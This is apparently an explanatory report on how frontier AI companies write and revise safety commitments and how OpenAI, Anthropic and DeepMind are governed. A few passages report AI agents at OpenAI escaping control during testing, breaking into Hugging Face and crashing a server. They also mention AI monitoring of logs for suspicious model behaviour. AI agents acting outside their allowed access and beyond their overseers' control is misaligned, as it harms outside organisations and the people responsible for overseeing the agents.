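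In every case the people who approve a model work for the company that wants to use it. Meta's Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also runs the unit that builds its models. Meta requires extra protection for the weights of a "critical" model only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Anthropic has a stronger check in one case, when it justifies going ahead largely because rivals' models are already dangerous. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must then both approve the risk report.

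Google may also conclude that releasing a model would add little risk if another company has already released an equally capable one with weaker safeguards. It may accept weaker security for its weights if competitors protect similar models less well. Each judgement can be reasonable by itself, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all.

### What happened to the pledge to stop

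In its first framework, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. That 2023 framework allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic repeated the commitment in October 2024 but widened the exception so that it could lower its requirements if any other developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

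The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic now promises to delay its work in two situations. In one, it has or will soon have a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and it has not yet matched their precautions. If Anthropic has one close competitor that is careless, neither situation applies. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

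Anthropic's reason is that a careful company that stopped alone would let careless ones set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen". Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would support an industry-wide pause only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped on the same conditions.

OpenAI loosened its pledge earlier. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) ruled out releasing a model rated above "medium" risk, or further developing one rated above "high". In April 2025 OpenAI said it would consider releasing "high" risk models with suitable precautions, and a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar, according to Fortune (2025). The change for "high" risk models is smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 ratings measured the risk left after safeguards, whereas the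 2025 levels describe what a model can do without them. The exception for rivals' releases does loosen the pledge, although OpenAI promised to announce any such adjustment and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as setting stronger requirements for reducing risk. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the new structure was clearer and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the critic concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not stated how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

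The 2025 text kept one firm instruction. If a model reached the "critical" level, OpenAI had to halt its development until the company had specified adequate safeguards for that level. OpenAI slowed development of GPT-6 Astra but still released it after warning in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the model might be critical in cybersecurity. Whether this complied with the instruction depends on when OpenAI decided what safeguards at the critical level had to achieve.

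### Following one threshold

In October 2024, Anthropic added to its safety policy a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. When Anthropic applied the threshold to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it determined that the model could not yet replace its entry-level researchers, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It rewrote the policy two weeks later.

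Under the current version, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly in large part because of automated research.

Doubling the speed is a demanding condition because progress multiplies from year to year. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold improvement overall. Fitting two such years into one would give 9², or an 81-fold improvement. At METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, the same calculation gives 9^1.9, or about 65-fold. METR used its own baseline, so its figure doesn't settle whether Anthropic had reached the threshold, but it shows that the company may have been close.

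Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet the threshold, because twice the effort need not produce twice the progress. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster acceleration. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that AI would not meet the threshold by only preventing a slowdown. This makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway self-improvement, but it means that a company whose models did most of its research could stay below the threshold for as long as its overall pace held steady.

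In a November 2 filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 9 it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model had not met it, though the company was uncertain. The next day it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other where the company's research is heading.

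Anthropic was right to let expectations of faster progress count, because by the time benchmarks show it, the research that caused it is already over. The company admitted on November 2 that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders cannot judge Anthropic's forecasts, because it does not specify in the filing which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it saw.

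Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log all critical work on its models and use AI to search those logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or other models. It also plans ambitious security projects, more thorough alignment tests and outside review of its risk reports. It recommends that the industry as a whole do more, including reaching roughly level 4 on a security scale from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. That level is meant to stop most attacks by the most capable states. Anthropic's security reportedly cannot withstand espionage by foreign states, so the company probably falls short of its own recommendation.

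The promise to delay would apply if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon build such a model. That would be hard to show while OpenAI is openly working towards an automated researcher. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, but the company listed this among its voluntary steps. The policy may change again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company is considering an update to keep people in control of how it develops frontier models.

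### Is revision learning or retreat?

Karnofsky argued in 2024 that companies should make conditional promises before anyone knew how to write them well, so that companies could learn which tests and safeguards worked, revise their policies, and give lawmakers something better to copy. He had a personal interest, as he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and he joined the company in 2025.

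Some of Anthropic's revisions fit his account. The company's first policy required full testing every three months, which led teams to prioritize the frequency of tests over their quality, so in 2024 it extended the interval to six months. It also stopped automatically requiring stricter safeguards when a model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own, because it had concluded that those abilities were less dangerous than it had assumed.

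In the same year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found several lapses. One round of tests was three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which could make a dangerous model look safe. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed better tracking and more flexible rules. Its decision to publish the lapses suggests that it was not trying to hide its failures, although it also chose what to look for.

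Other revisions seem timed to suit the laboratory. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees who might steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic explained that criminals were more likely to bypass a model's safeguards with clever prompts than to obtain its weights from an employee. This may be correct, but the timing makes the explanation less convincing.

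If a company revises a commitment because of something it learned, it should be able to point to a discovery about its models, tests or safeguards. Anthropic can do that for most of its 2024 changes, but not for dropping its pledge to pause, which it did because of what it expected competitors to do. The decision may still have been wise, since a pause by one company might achieve little. But the 2023 pledge was valuable because it was supposed to hold under commercial pressure, and Anthropic withdrew it before the situation it feared had occurred. Outsiders should therefore treat its remaining promises as honest forecasts of what it intends to do, and give them less weight as they become harder to keep.

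Anthropic has replaced part of the old system with public goals on which it grades itself, and it has met some of them early. It launched its planned security projects by April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it also built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, finishing in October, almost three months ahead of schedule. This work is useful, but Anthropic designed the goals to be achievable, so meeting them is weak evidence of whether it would accept a large loss for the sake of safety.

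### The record on other promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, and nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, for which 11 of them scored zero. A zero may mean only that a company hasn't described its security publicly, so outsiders can't tell which companies kept that commitment.

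At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Most of the leading American laboratories published on time, but xAI had only a draft by the deadline and finished its framework in August 2025. Anthropic now refuses to make commitments that would hold whatever its competitors do. This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which made no exception for rivals' behaviour.

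*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) compared twelve of the resulting documents with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best parts of all twelve would have reached 52%. Almost none of the documents gave a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified when the company would pause development. The study assessed what companies wrote rather than what they did, and a laboratory can behave better than its policy requires, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

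In August 2025, 60 British politicians wrote that Google had broken commitments it made in Seoul by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly giving details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul.

OpenAI's clearest broken promise was its July 2023 pledge to give a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team was to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to that share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. Although the pledge was unusually easy to measure, OpenAI never published the figures needed to check it. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote that it had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved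 the team. Sam Altman publicly agreed with Leike that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against racing to build superintelligence, asks a panel of experts to grade companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies scored in the D range. No company did better than a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses people. The grades partly reflect the panel's judgement, so small differences between companies mean little. The low marks for long-term plans are more informative because every company received them.

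Anthropic's limits on military use have held under much more pressure than its pledge to pause. It asked the Pentagon for assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

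These limits may have been easier to keep because Anthropic could refuse particular uses while still selling Claude to everyone else. A pause in development would put the whole business at risk. The dispute also shows that governments, as well as competitors, can threaten a company's safety promises.

### What became law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

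- publish a safety framework and follow it
- explain any significant change to the framework within 30 days
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it
- tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger
- send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is a trivial sum for the largest laboratories, though a public finding that a company had broken its commitments could harm it more.

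The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the law, but it must still meet the Act's requirements by other means. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, and it can require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

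European rules have already led OpenAI to bring back a risk it had dropped. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a category of severe risk and relied on its terms of service to address it instead. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the new laws, has risk levels for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that companies are to assess under the European code.

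California mostly lets companies choose their own thresholds and safeguards, then holds them to what they wrote, which gives them a reason to write less or to write vaguely. The first prominent dispute was about vague wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" in cybersecurity, and the Midas Project read the Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

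OpenAI's interpretation of the rule may well be what its staff intended. But the company wrote the rule, interpreted it and ran the tests that determined whether it applied, so a regulator would have little independent basis for disagreeing. Clearer legal definitions and outside testing would help.

Anthropic supported SB 53, but in June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that transparency laws were no longer enough, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The company proposed mandatory outside testing for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and a federal agency that could block or withdraw a model. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Such an agency could require every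 large American laboratory to meet the same conditions. That would remove much of Anthropic's stated reason for giving up its pledge to pause, though it would still face foreign competitors.

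## Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic?

A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and can stop the company's releases, but nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board, while the seven co-founders control almost every other shareholder vote. Both companies adopted these arrangements so that a public mission could take priority over profit. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say they exist to benefit humanity. Whether anyone could hold OpenAI or Anthropic to that mission depends partly on legal documents and partly on whose departure could severely damage the company.

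### A charity with a company inside it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. It had no shareholders, and its directors had a legal duty to serve its charitable purpose. Elon Musk, one of the founders, gave $38 million in the early years. Donations could not pay for the computing power the researchers wanted, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, starting with $1 billion from Microsoft. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary.

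OpenAI also capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. Anything above the caps would go to the non-profit. Very few investments return 100 times their cost, so the cap did little to restrain ordinary commercial ambition and mattered mainly if OpenAI built something valuable enough to transform the economy.

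### The board dismisses Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board, and he resigned from the company. The directors had the legal right to do this. Microsoft had no vote, although it put $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023.

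Within three days, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Many of them also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed. Altman was back in charge within a week, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

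OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive, but it could not keep a working company if the staff then left. Most of the company's value lay in what its staff knew, and Microsoft had the computers and technology licences they needed to continue their work elsewhere.

The board might have done better if it had prepared more. It gave the staff almost no evidence against Altman and went through two interim chief executives in three days. If it had dismissed him for overriding a failed safety test, for example, more employees might have supported it. The board still won some concessions. Altman and Brockman returned without their board seats, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale concluded that his conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board.

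### What departing staff could say

Employees had shown that they could overrule the board, but OpenAI had been restricting what they could say once they left. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it or disclose that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for some was most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who complained of a "chilling effect" on publication, refused to sign and expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth.

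Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity, that he had not known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity, some of them with his signature. The signatures do not prove that he knew, because chief executives sign many papers they have not read closely. OpenAI dropped the terms that month and released most former employees from their promises. The provision could still have kept people quiet for years even if OpenAI never enforced it, and no one can know how many warnings former employees withheld.

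### The 2025 conversion

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its non-profit's control of the company and leave the non-profit as a wealthy shareholder. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could challenge the plan because they supervise charities. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the proposal to end the non-profit's control. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against the plan, credits the attorneys general with forcing the change. In October 2025 Delaware issued a statement of no objection to a revised plan, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he would not oppose it in court, Fortune (2025) reported.

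The subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the company, worth $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). In return, it gave up its claim to everything above the investors' caps.

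Suppose the caps totaled $1 trillion (an invented figure) and the non-profit would have received nothing until investors had reached them. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1.2 trillion, the non-profit would receive $312 billion under the new terms, compared with $200 billion under the old ones. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the non-profit would receive $1.3 trillion instead of $4 trillion. The new terms are therefore better for the non-profit if OpenAI is moderately successful, but worse in the extreme case for which OpenAI designed the caps.

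The foundation kept control through a special class of shares. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, sets out the main conditions:

- Only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- The company needs the foundation's approval to change its mission, sell itself or create most new kinds of shares that vote on directors.
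- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The company must provide the staff and resources the foundation reasonably needs. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation decides.
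- The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or weakens its own rights.

Delaware imposed similar conditions. It also asked for advance notice of significant changes in governance, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The rule on safety is much stricter than ordinary company law. Directors of a public benefit corporation usually have to balance profit against their public purpose, and in Delaware only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them for doing it badly. The rule forbids OpenAI's directors to balance the two when a decision concerns safety. But the memorandum does not define "safety and security", and almost any decision about a frontier model could count. The notice period gives the attorney general time to go to court but no veto. The foundation's directors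 can also give up the special shares, and with them their control.

### How the foundation has used its powers

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the safety committee. He testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and activists who opposed the conversion, reports this testimony and calls it encouraging.

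It partly answers Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. The committee evidently has some influence, but OpenAI has not identified the two models or said how long the delays lasted, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has ever stopped a release that the company badly wanted.

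A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so the committee's power to halt releases could not have prevented it. But the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, and there had been warnings. On June 27 OpenAI's security staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that the tests did not have to stop. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. The company repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.

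It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". A few part-time directors can review a report before a launch, but without their own staff they are unlikely to discover a problem that the company's engineers have missed or played down.

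The two boards also have mostly the same members. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year under the agreement, counts eleven foundation directors. All except Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined on September 9, also sit on the company's board. If all eleven vote, Kolter and Christiano would need four of the other nine to vote with them to have a majority. Those nine, who include Altman, would be judging decisions they had made or allowed as directors of the company.

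Several directors have other business with OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run financial companies that are OpenAI customers. Taylor's company, Sierra, is an OpenAI partner. Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. These ties don't show that any director made a bad decision, but they make the board less independent than the small number of OpenAI employees on it suggests. The foundation itself has a stake of nearly $200 billion, so even a director with no outside interests may want the company to grow to fund more charitable work.

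### OpenAI in court

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had "stolen a charity". *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted the court to return more than $130 billion to the non-profit, remove both men from their posts and undo the conversion. OpenAI replied that his donations had come with no promise to remain a non-profit, that he had once wanted a for-profit company himself, and that he was now trying to hurt a competitor of his own company, xAI.

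On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury of nine took about 90 minutes to decide that Musk had sued too late. California law allows three years for claims about a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal, but Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that the judge expected an appeal to be difficult because when Musk learned of the alleged breach is a question of fact.

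The verdict removed a threat to OpenAI's structure but did not settle whether the company had betrayed its charitable purpose. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that two law professors testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, which had made the non-profit very rich. The non-profit's wealth is a fair defence if its purpose was to raise money, but a weaker one for a charity that exists to make a particular technology safe, because wealth cannot fully replace control over that technology.

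The attorneys general have much more power than Musk. On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued the company and the foundation over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it had investigated the incidents openly and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

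According to Xinhua, Bonta's complaint relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. He could have brought such a case against a laboratory that had no foundation. He wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, which would total $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants. Courts can count violations in other ways, but the orders he seeks on how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter far more than the penalties.

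### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. They can therefore give up some profit for safety without breaking their duty to shareholders, but the law does not specify how much.

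In 2023 Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust to strengthen that commitment. The trustees choose their own successors and may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The trust owns a single share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Unlike OpenAI's foundation, it does not gain financially when Anthropic's value rises.

The trust has not always used this power fully. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board as it stood in early October. The trust could fill four of the seven seats but had left one vacant. Its three directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The other three were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei; and an investors' representative. If the two groups had disagreed,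 Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote.

### The founders' share

Anthropic changed its structure again before listing on the stock market. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners | Almost none | Yes |
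| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The single Class F share has 50.1% of the total votes, which is 0.501/0.499, or about 1.004, times as many as all the Class A shares together. If there are 7 billion Class A votes, it has about 7.03 billion. If Anthropic later doubles the number of Class A shares, the founders' votes double too, so selling new shares never dilutes their control.

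The seven co-founders decide by majority how to cast this vote. Any four of them can therefore outvote the other three and every public investor combined, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, but Dario Amodei cannot do so alone. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

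Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder also has about 1.6% of the total vote through ordinary shares. When all seven agree, they control about 61% of the vote. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing the special share's 50.1% of the vote, because that share is separate from their financial stakes.

The founders' control ends if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. Anthropic then waits another 450 days before cancelling the share, about 18 months in all. Ordinary shareholders then elect the directors whom the trust does not. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

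### If the founders and the trust disagree

If the trustees decided that Dario Amodei was taking reckless risks, they could not dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. But they could replace the directors they elect with people willing to dismiss him, and those directors would form a majority of the board. The founders could not block the dismissal by voting for different directors, because their 50.1% does not apply to those seats.

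They might be able to change the trust instead. In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, which it described as a safety measure in case the experiment went wrong. Before the listing, loops found no way in the company's charter to override the trust without its consent, and concluded that the procedure must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

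If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is well protected from investors but not from the people it is supposed to supervise. OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff would have a formal vote, and they too might side with a popular chief executive whose success had made them rich. The trustees would have to act quickly and with evidence that convinced employees.

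| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a release | Company leaders, or the foundation's safety committee | Company leaders or the board; the trust has to act through the directors it elects |
| Replace the chief executive | The company's board, which the foundation appoints | The board, most of which the trust elects |
| Change who has control | The foundation can give up its special shares after notifying California | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust, by Mowshowitz's reading |

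OpenAI has stronger oversight of releases, because a named committee can intervene directly and has already asked for delays. Anthropic's trustees are more independent, since they don't run the company or gain when its value rises. But Mowshowitz considers the trust better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. Anthropic's board also has its own safety and risk committee. In October its members were Narasimhan and Liddell, neither of whom made his career in AI research.

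### Protection from investors

The main argument for these structures is that safety often costs money before it produces visible results. Shareholders can ordinarily replace directors who delay a profitable model, or sell to a buyer who won't. Anthropic's shareholders can do neither while the founders and the trust agree. Investors bought shares even though the company had warned them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests.

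Anthropic listed on November 19 and raised $81 billion, more than any previous public offering. Its shares at one point fell below the listing price but were 45% above it by early December, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). By then the company had announced its training delay of at least six weeks. Shareholders could not have voted to stop the delay, and the share price suggests that most did not mind. But they had little reason to object to a pause that short, so the price is weak evidence of what would happen if Anthropic withheld a leading product for a year.

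Investors and customers can also apply pressure without voting. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at about $800 billion. Customers who switch to a rival's model reduce the revenue the company needs to meet those commitments. But Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand even before the offering and was earning more cash than it spent, so it could survive a costly delay for some time.

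OpenAI has less financial room for delay than Anthropic. It loses far more money and has promised to spend about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast for the quarter. It has also cut the size of its latest funding round and lowered the valuation it was seeking. Its safety committee is legally allowed to ignore what a delay would cost shareholders, but the company still has to persuade investors to provide more money, and it hopes to list its own shares in 2027.

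Staff can push a company toward more or less caution. OpenAI's employees helped bring back their chief executive in 2023, but Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI in 2020, partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety. An employee who thinks a company is becoming reckless can join a competitor or start one. The risk of losing staff gives management a reason to listen, but when such employees leave, the company has fewer people who would object the next time.

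The founders' voting power protects their decisions from investors, whether those decisions are cautious or reckless. They have strong reasons to care about safety and have staked their reputations on it, but they also own shares worth billions of dollars and believe that Anthropic must stay at the frontier to do any good. If they underestimated a danger, public shareholders could not correct them, and the trustees would have to be willing to replace directors whom the trustees themselves had chosen.

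## Who controls the laboratories inside larger companies?

The parent company's chief executive makes the final decisions on safety at Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI, which SpaceX owns. None of them has a foundation or trust above it, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. DeepMind's founders tried for years to get a similar arrangement and failed. Each parent company has a board, but the directors' legal duty is to the company and its shareholders, not to a public mission.

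### DeepMind's attempt to stay independent

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for an estimated $650 million. 9to5Google, citing the magazine 1843, reported that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind might ever build. The agreement's written terms offered stronger protection than OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust offers today, because they covered the technology itself and not just board seats.

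DeepMind would not name the board's members, although The Guardian asked for details more than once. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended DeepMind's silence, telling the newspaper that the board dealt with long-term questions, so it mattered more to set it up well than quickly. He added that he knew of no other small group that had won such a promise from a large buyer. But outsiders could not tell whether the board ever met or whether Google would obey it.

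DeepMind's founders also sought legal independence. They thought no single company should control the AI they hoped to build, so one of their ideas was to use a legal structure common among non-profit groups, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). In April 2021, Demis Hassabis told his staff that the talks had ended without a deal. DeepMind's work would be reviewed by an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives, which replaced the original board that was supposed to restrain Google. The Verge identified the new board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council.

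DeepMind had little bargaining power with Alphabet, which owned it outright and covered its losses, including £477 million in 2019 alone. The merger with Google Brain in April 2023 made separation even less likely, because the combined laboratory built Gemini, which Google needed for its search engine, phones and cloud business.

### The change of August 2026

On August 5, 2026, Demis Hassabis gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over as a senior vice president. He reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and does not have the title of chief executive himself (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

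Hassabis's new job as chair looks more like an adviser's than that of a typical chair, who heads a board that can dismiss managers. In a memo reproduced in the Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*, Pichai wrote that Hassabis would advise "across models and research". Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini's development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve developers. Pichai did not mention safety reviews.

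The change put the laboratory closer to Google's business. Senior managers in Google Cloud welcomed it as a sign that Gemini would be steered more directly towards products, according to a Reuters source cited in Hindustan Times' *Inside Google's AI reset*. Some people who had worked with Hassabis thought he put science ahead of near-term revenue. When Kavukcuoglu took over, Google's next flagship model had already missed a planned June launch.

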